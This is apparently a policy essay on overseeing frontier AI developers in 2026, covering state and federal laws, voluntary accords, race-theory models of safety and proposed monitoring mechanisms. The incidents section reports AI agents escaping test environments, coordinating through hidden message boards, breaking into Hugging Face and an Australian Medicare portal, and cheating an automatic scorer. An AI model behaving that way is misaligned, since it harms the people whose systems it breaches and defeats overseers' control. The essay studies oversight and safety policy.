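California's attorney general can sue a developer that violates SB 53, but the law gives no official the power to delay or recall a model. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's fullest duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Developers would probably worry more about bad publicity and having to hand over documents in a lawsuit.

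In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 was meant to create a public register of AI auditors. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. Those audits would give a state better evidence than a company's own account, but they are at least a year away.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States can still investigate under older laws, and Virkkunen told ECO that several are already looking into the 2026 incidents.

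### Voluntary tests and a voluntary accord

The US and British governments test frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or wait for its approval.

Government experts have found real faults in AI systems when companies voluntarily gave them access for testing. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of the computer session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

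The danger is that a company can stop cooperating when it matters most, such as when a rival is about to release a better model. It can also limit what testers see or how long they have.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on goodwill too. According to AP, Trump signed it with six chief executives:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Sundar Pichai of Google
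- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia

In the accord, all the main American developers promised internal controls, a board committee to oversee them, and internal and external auditors to assess safety. Their shared commitment to outside audits is useful because each company has less reason to fear that only its rivals will avoid the cost. The accord also allows for later regulation.

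But the accord carries no legal penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. An American company that breaks a public promise can sometimes be guilty of deceiving its customers. However, the federal officials who would bring such a case work for an administration that prefers "self-policing". The accord's effectiveness also depends on who picks the auditors and what they may publish. Until the companies settle those questions, the accord gives the public little reason to change its mind about federal oversight.

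### What China's rules cover

China acted before the EU and the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can order the company to fix or suspend the service, so they can stop a product before or after its release.

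The tests mainly cover what a chatbot tells people. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. A model could pass these tests and still be able to break into a hospital's computers.

The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This leaves much the same gap as the EU's exemption for research. But the Chinese government has many other ways to put pressure on a company, and its officials may know far more about unreleased models than we would expect from the rules. Outsiders can't verify how much officials know or whether they use that knowledge to make AI safer, so it's harder to judge China's oversight from its formal powers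 than it is to judge the EU's.

### The Medicare portal

These laws may do little to help a government when an AI agent enters its own systems, as one of the 2026 incidents shows. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. Until then, it couldn't use OpenAI's records, which might have helped it fix the weakness or find out what the agent had opened.

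Whether OpenAI was slow to report depends on when its staff found out, since reporting deadlines usually run from discovery. If they knew in June, the company withheld the information from a foreign government for months. If they found out only in September, they may have reported it promptly, but they had gone almost three months without knowing what their agent had done. Virkkunen told ECO that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. In that case, a reporting law would help little unless it also required developers to keep and check proper logs.

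None of the AI laws above clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia, even if it knew at once:

- **California:** SB 53 was in force, but its reporting duty covers a short list of "critical safety incidents". These include injuries caused by loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Opening some files would probably not qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell officials in California, not Australia.
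- **New York:** The RAISE Act was not yet in force.
- **The EU:** Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. By the Commission official's reading, though, the Act reaches a model that escapes from testing only if it affects the EU market, and an Australian government website is not part of that market.
- **The White House accord:** The companies signed it 19 days after Australia found out, and it is voluntary.

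Australia had no general AI law, having decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information, but the duty falls mainly on whoever holds the information. In this case the Australian government held it, and could not report the breach because it didn't know about it.

Notice within a few days would have been feasible. Leading House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. But this is only a request, and the reports would go to Congress, not to the victim. On this evidence, people outside the United States have good reason to doubt that their governments would learn of such an incident quickly, however competent their officials are.

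### What the new Congress can and can't do

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities will make it much easier to find out what developers are doing, but only slightly easier to stop them.

Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. They can do both without the president's signature or Republican votes. A committee could ask OpenAI for the messages that show when its staff learned of the Medicare incident, and question its executives about them under oath. The National Law Review advises companies to prepare by listing their past incidents, which suggests that the threat of a subpoena alone may improve record-keeping.

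If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to Trump. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, though that takes time. Congress also has few staff who could interpret a frontier model's test results. A special House panel on AI could build that expertise, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

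A hearing can embarrass a company into delaying a model, but the government would normally need a new law to order a delay. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote indefinitely. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 4 Republican votes.

Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A few Republicans have proposed AI restrictions, but that is little evidence that 42 would defy a president of their party.

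A more promising route is to attach AI rules to a bill that Trump can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. According to the National Law Review, narrow bipartisan measures, such as online child safety rules and limits on chip exports, have the best chance of passing. It expects comprehensive rules to wait until after the 2028 elections unless there is a major AI incident.

But Democrats can stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, because that would also take a new law. States may therefore do more than Congress in the next two years. After the November elections, Democrats hold 30 of the 50 governorships and have full control of six more state governments than before.

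### The case for light regulation

The strongest reason to keep rules light is that governments could easily make things worse. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that Trump's veto could push Congress towards rules that deal with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The administration takes a similar view. In March 2026 it asked Congress to protect children, electricity prices, intellectual property and free speech, and to teach Americans to use AI. AP's list of the administration's goals does not include independent tests of frontier models.

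Opponents of new rules can point out that breaking into computers, defrauding customers and selling dangerous products are already illegal. Courts can apply those laws to AI without Congress predicting what AI will look like in five years. A company that might have to pay for the damage it causes also has a reason to be careful, and it usually knows better than an official where its product could go wrong.

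This works best when the victim knows what happened. The Australian government could hardly have sued over an intrusion that nobody had told it about. Computer crime laws are also hard to apply, because they usually require that a person meant to gain access, and an AI agent may break into a system without anyone at the company intending it. Existing law can punish some harm afterwards, but it doesn't let officials inspect a model beforehand.

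Cost is another concern, especially for small firms. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $2 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $1 billion, but 20% for one earning $10 million. Large developers might welcome a rule that keeps out new competitors. The laws in California and New York mostly avoid this problem by applying their most extensive duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's duties on systemic-risk models have no revenue threshold, so the concern is stronger there.

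Early rules can also be wrong. For example, developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less training compute, so a dangerous model could one day fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. A harmless model above the threshold would still have to go through all the paperwork. To reduce this risk, California has a state agency review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

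Finally, strict regulation could make companies less open. An engineer might speak freely to a government tester who is there to help, but call a lawyer first if the tester can impose a fine. The quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is evidence for the cooperative approach. It would be a mistake to replace the voluntary institutes with inspectors who understand less, even if they see more documents.

These are good arguments against detailed rules on how to build AI or making every small developer get a licence, but they are much weaker against a duty to report. Telling the owner of a computer system that an AI agent has broken into it would cost even a small firm very little.

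## How can a race make AI less safe, and what would monitoring change?

The smaller a developer's lead in a race, the less cautious it can be without losing that lead, so a close rival may leave it little room for caution. This can happen even when every competitor dreads a disaster. Game theorists' models suggest that a minimum safety standard would help a great deal, provided each competitor can be sure the others are meeting it. AI companies' conduct in 2026 fits this theory fairly well. They asked for common limits much stricter than those they set themselves, though they also slowed down alone more often than the simplest model predicts.

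### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

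A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are only two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. The follower's expected payoff is then about s − d, its chance of succeeding. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

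s − d > s(1 − e), or more simply s > d/e.

The leader can raise its safety level to d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, without tempting the follower to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 0.6. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6. The follower's payoff would then be about 0.6, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for staying behind.

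Both teams understand the danger, and neither is reckless. Both would lose everything in a disaster and would prefer a safer race, but neither can make the race safer alone without losing it.

By the same formula, a smaller lead or greater enmity makes a race more dangerous. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. If enmity falls to 0.25 instead, safety rises to 0.8. More competitors usually add danger because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

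### What a safety floor would do

Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to be more careful, but they don't work out what an agreement would do. Their model is easy to extend. Suppose a law requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.8. The follower can no longer overtake by dropping to 0.6, so the leader stays ahead with any safety level below 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, including almost complete safety.

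The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. All figures are approximate because the winner must stay slightly below the level that would produce a tie.

| Safety floor of 0.8 | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Leader | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| On the leader only | Follower | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| On both, and both obey | Leader | Almost 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
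| On both, but the follower secretly cheats | Follower | 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both teams do better with a shared minimum safety standard than with none, even the team that is behind, which loses the race either way. This is why fierce competitors might sincerely ask a government to regulate them all.

The last row shows why the floor needs monitoring. The follower has to cheat only slightly to win, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. A leader that suspected this would cut its own precautions in advance, and the two could end up back at a 60% chance of disaster.

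Monitoring can work even if it's imperfect. If inspectors miss any shortfall smaller than 0.1, the follower can drop to a safety level of 0.7 undetected. The leader can still maintain 0.9, so the chance of disaster is about 10%. But a very low floor would achieve nothing. In the example without a law, the follower would go no lower than 0.2, so a floor of 0.1 wouldn't change either team's choice. A real standard that required only what the least careful developer already does would probably be just as useless.

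Real safety is not a single number, and no regulator could measure whether a company had reached 0.8. The example shows the direction of a common standard's effect, but the size of that effect depends on invented figures.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

We might expect any information about competitors to make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

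| | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A strong team that knows only its own capability assumes it is probably ahead and has room to be careful. If it learns its rival is close behind, it skips safety precautions. Ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, but companies can hardly avoid learning how good their own models are, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. Which is safer depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions.

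The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by making the chance of winning rise with a team's advantage. A parameter called decisiveness sets how steeply it rises. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 77% of the time when it is 6.

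They conclude that letting states know each other's capabilities is usually safer than secrecy, except when a race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In one of their examples, secrecy becomes safer when decisiveness rises above about 6. When luck matters, a state gains less by sacrificing safety for a small advantage, and competitors who see that they are far apart have little reason to take risks.

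Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of rivals seeing that they are close. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 it hurried and launched its own four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model and don't test it. A secret weapons programme is also a poor example of safety.

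Nobody knows how decisive a lead in the AI race would be. The leading American companies have stayed within a few months of one another, so a small lead has not settled the race so far. A small lead could matter more if AI takes over more of the work of building AI, because the leading company might then use its better AI to move further ahead.

Monitoring capability therefore needs to be kept separate from monitoring safety. Capability monitoring measures how strong a developer's models are, and publishing the results may calm a rival that is far behind or alarm one that is close. Safety monitoring checks whether the developer's test environments are secure, whether anyone reads its agents' logs, and whether it fixes the faults it finds. In the example above, safety monitoring lets each team believe the other is keeping to the floor.

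Information about safety and information about capability overlap in practice, since an inspector can't judge whether safeguards are strong enough without knowing what an AI system can do. But an inspector can learn both and publish mainly the findings on safety. The race model therefore gives some support to Anthropic's decision to remove competitively useful details from METR's report, as long as those details were about capability.

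### Who bears the harm

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster hurts everyone equally, but in Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), it hurts only the developer who ignored safety. Safe developers spend resources on safety and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones save those resources and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The risk grows in proportion to how often a developer ignores safety.

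Leaving aside the cost of precautions, a developer that doubles its speed by being unsafe still comes out ahead unless its chance of a ruinous setback is above 50%. Even so, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can backfire if governments impose it without checking whether private and public interests conflict. This is a good argument against strict rules for a product whose failures mainly hurt its maker, but a weaker argument against strict rules for AI agents that break into other people's computers.

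*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the size of a possible catastrophe will make everyone careful, as some people hope. Suppose that finishing first is worth V and that, whoever does so, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses D. The winner can expect V − 0.1D and the loser −0.1D, so finishing first is better by V, however large D is. A greater catastrophe makes both outcomes worse but gives no extra reason to hold back, because the rival would run the same risk anyway. The argument fails if one side can influence the other, for example by agreeing to wait if the other does too.

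The harm can also come from a developer that doesn't win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too, because each side bears only part of the consequences of its carelessness. In the version of their model where no state knows any state's capability, each side's safety level can fall by 45% if both sides matter equally and enmity is 0.9. A race in which both sides' precautions matter resembles 2026 more closely than a race with a single decisive test, because agents from more than one company escaped during the race.

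*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that three AI companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race and 5.8% if they follow a common rule. The 75% is an assumption taken from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who are unusually worried about AI. When the starting figure is 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The benefit of coordination then shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, so it depends heavily on how dangerous one thought AI was to begin with.

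Making the technology itself safer doesn't guarantee less risk either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show that competitors may respond by using it sooner or more boldly, just as drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes. They also find that a state that is behind usually avoids a risky technology until it catches up, unless it is fairly capable and the rivals are very hostile.

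In all these models, developers can't make deals. In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then working with OpenAI, argued that companies can often escape the trap by changing the conditions that create it. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other, share the gains from it and share the losses if it fails. It also becomes more likely when a company that cooperates would lose little if its rival didn't, and the rival would gain little by exploiting it. Monitoring gives companies a reason to trust each other, and catching a cheat early limits the honest company's losses.

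### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported that the company did so to avoid slowing down, and under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost what the formula d/e predicts, since the company made its caution depend on its lead. Anthropic could reasonably argue that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace. But the race is most dangerous when competitors are close, which is when Anthropic would not pause under the new policy.

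OpenAI's behaviour fits the theory less well. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, and that the company says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

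A selfish company in the simple model wouldn't do this unless it could give up some of its lead. OpenAI was ahead of most competitors, though not Anthropic. It had also just had embarrassing incidents that could have led to lawsuits or new laws, so some of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI, as in Han and colleagues' model. The pauses didn't stop the company's business for long. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

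OpenAI also says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Unlike METR's chart of task lengths, safety monitoring would provide that information.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Some of the limits would need government support because agreements between competitors raise legal problems. He also pointed readers to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter or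 praising an essay takes little effort, so the best test of such support is what the companies did next.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk's support was more limited. He said research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it but does little about the dangers Amodei had stressed, such as a model escaping during testing or helping build its successor.

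In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. His suspicion is fair, because a leader gains more than a follower from a rule that freezes their positions. In the worked example, a common floor raises the leader's payoff by 0.6 and the follower's by 0.3, but both gain, and so does everyone a disaster would hurt. The leader's motive is a good reason to let somebody else write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

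*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law and described what Anthropic was doing without one. The company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

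Anthropic accepted between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wanted for everyone. In a race, we would expect this from a company that sincerely wants more caution, because it can be more cautious if its competitors have to match it. A company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much might do the same, so we can't infer Anthropic's motives from the gap alone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also said that voluntary measures were not enough, since one careless company could endanger the public.

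Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A share price can move for many reasons in a single day, particularly when the company has been public for less than two weeks, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any slowdown is commercially ruinous.

Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works better for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into two races at once, towards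 better practices and towards superintelligence. He doubts that the best current practices are nearly good enough to justify this. The spread of outside evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI supports Amodei's view, though thezvi says neither company has given the evaluators all the access it promised.

Other critics think slowing down is too weak a response. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would take away the reason to race instead of making the race safer. It would need even better monitoring than a slowdown, because a developer who secretly built the banned AI would have no competition.

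As a middle option, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and not pass it until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One measure he suggests is perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks unknown new abilities could appear at 0.68 to 0.70. But companies use different data, so their scores are not directly comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score.

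The race model suggests another problem with a capability limit. Developers waiting at the same line would have no lead over one another, so they would have no room for safety once they started again. The evidence they must provide before crossing the line therefore matters more than where the line is. OpenAI's later essay, which The Free Press Journal describes, partly addresses this by requiring sufficient safeguards at each threshold. The limit would then serve as a minimum safety standard, if someone other than the developer checked the safeguards.

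### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Most people who oppose a slowdown don't deny that AI is dangerous, but they argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the world will get the same dangerous technology from a government that jails its critics. A military lead could also be impossible to win back. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei accepts much of this argument and gives it as a reason for not stopping altogether.

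The argument's strength depends partly on how long the slowdown lasts. WSOC-TV quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of such a lead. His proposed law would use up more. If companies built two much more capable models a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each, the waits would total four to six months a year. The real delay would be shorter because companies could continue other work while they waited, but over a few years these delays could eliminate the lead if China didn't slow down too.

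The race model also gives the argument some support. In the earlier table, a floor that binds only the leader makes it lose the race and lowers its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.3. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%, because a follower facing a careful leader needs to cut fewer corners. A government that cared only about its own country's payoff would still choose to race.

That changes when the competitors are closer. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity still at 0.5, racing gives the leader a safety level, and so a payoff, of only 0.2. If the leader instead commits to a safety level of 0.8, the follower wins with a level of about 0.7, and the leader's payoff is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The leader is therefore better off losing to a fairly careful rival than winning a race that probably ends in disaster. Racing becomes the better choice again if enmity is above about 0.83, when the leader would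 consider the rival's success almost as bad as a disaster.

Much of the disagreement over China therefore depends on how bad people think a world led by Chinese AI would be compared with one in which nobody controls AI. People who think the two are nearly equally bad will want to race even if the risk of losing control is high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who reason this way could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. People who think losing control would be far worse should be willing to give up some of the lead, though the model may make this option look better than it is, because it assumes that the follower would be as good at safety as the leader and would take every precaution it could.

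American policy can also lengthen the lead. Amodei wants export controls on chips and limits on China's use of foreign data centres alongside the slowdown. These measures would allow more time but could make China more hostile. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first proposal an attempt to keep China behind. In an invented example, if controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would be 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, down slightly from 0.4. Anyone who defends the controls as a safety measure has to consider both effects.

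The China argument is strongest against a long, unconditional and unilateral American slowdown, which hardly any of the main proposals call for. It is much weaker against duties that barely slow a developer down, such as reporting incidents and securing test environments. It would also be weaker if each country could check that the other was slowing down.

### Is the race partly talk?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at the University of Cambridge, warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed. When one government announces that it must win, the other has reason to hurry, which then makes the first government seem right. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that there is little evidence of an all-out Chinese drive for superintelligence, and he doubts that the United States and China are in the race that American leaders describe.

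Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a close historical parallel. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a German atomic bomb had similarly driven the American bomb project. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the project had he known that Germany would fail.

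These examples show that a country can race hard against a rival that is barely competing, but they don't show that China is such a rival. Chinese companies build frontier models and, if Amodei's estimate is right, are at most about a year behind. A government that wanted superintelligence would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Talk about China doesn't explain the race between American companies either, because, as Karpf points out, they are competing for customers and investors' money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and it would still have to compete with OpenAI if China had no AI industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is therefore a reason to be suspicious when a company cites China to avoid a domestic safety rule, since the rule would also bind its main competitors.

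The missile case also supports learning more about a rival. Secrecy and boasting made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, and better information would have shown American leaders that they had time to be careful. If American officials overestimate China's AI effort in the same way, reliable information could make the race less dangerous even before either side agreed to limits.

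## How could a government monitor AI developers at home?

A government can monitor AI developers by requiring reports, sending in auditors and protecting employees who speak up. It can also give itself the power to shut a model down. A duty to report early warning signs would probably have helped most in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. A power to halt the model would have added little by itself, because OpenAI could have stopped its own test but saw no need to. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills that would create these powers. One of the best known, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not cover the Hugging Face incident.

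| Mechanism | What the government learns | Who gathers the information | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports on training runs and internal models** | Which powerful models exist, including unreleased ones | The developer | A model crosses a size threshold |
| **Incident reports** | What has gone wrong | The developer, sometimes the victim | An event on a legal list |
| **Independent audits and embedded evaluators** | Whether the developer's safety claims are true | Outside specialists | A schedule, a planned release or something an evaluator notices |
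| **Whistleblower protection** | What the developer left out | Employees and contractors | One person's decision to speak |
| **Disclosure of AI's part in AI research** | How fast the developer's models may improve | The developer, ideally checked by an auditor | AI's contribution passes a set level |
| **Power to halt a model** | Nothing new | Officials, relying on the other mechanisms | A finding of danger, or a missing licence |

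### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them as agents in closed environments that were meant to keep them off the internet. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gives this sequence:

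- **May:** Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on a server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.
- **26–27 June:** Agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that the test need not stop.
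- **4–7 July:** The overloaded server failed. Staff found the break-in, took the server offline, closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- **8–13 July:** Agents set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet. With login details that were already exposed online, they got into Hugging Face, and from 11 July they compromised parts of its main systems.
- **16–21 July:** Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

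*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies risks from AI. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code. A model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, for roughly 5%.

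### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the bills with sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Developers would have to publish information about these models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Companies that only use other firms' AI would have the lightest duties.

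Lau and colleagues report that Trahan began reworking the bill after the election and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Much of the dispute is about state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own reporting and audit requirements on developers, while Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws. Under the original, California could lose the reports it already receives before Congress knew whether the federal reports were any good.

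| Proposal | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Safety plans, incident reports, outside verifiers, emergency orders | In a House committee since July |
| **Reworked FRONTIER Act** | Wider incident reports, disclosure and audit of AI that improves AI | An outline from 19 November, with no bill text a week later |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | A required shutdown function and federal orders to use it | In a House committee since July |
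| **Senator Maria Cantwell's framework** | Federal safety standards, audits before release, prompt incident reports | Six principles, not a bill |
| **CLAIM Act** | A right to sue developers over what their AI systems do | Discussion draft |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** | Protection for employees who report dangers | In a House committee since May 2025 |

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran wrote the Kill Switch Act. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it isn't, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. That will probably happen, because Lieu will then hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. But on 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

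### Reports on training runs and internal models

Under a registration duty, a developer would tell the government when it starts a very large training run, so that regulators know the model exists and can ask good questions about it. The developer would later report which unreleased models its staff are using, for what purpose and with which safeguards.

Officials can check part of this against other records, because a large run is hard to hide. Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then needs

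10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

which is about two months on 50,000 chips. Few companies have that many, and the firms that supply the chips and the electricity keep their own accounts. The regulator would also have those two months to prepare before the model was finished.

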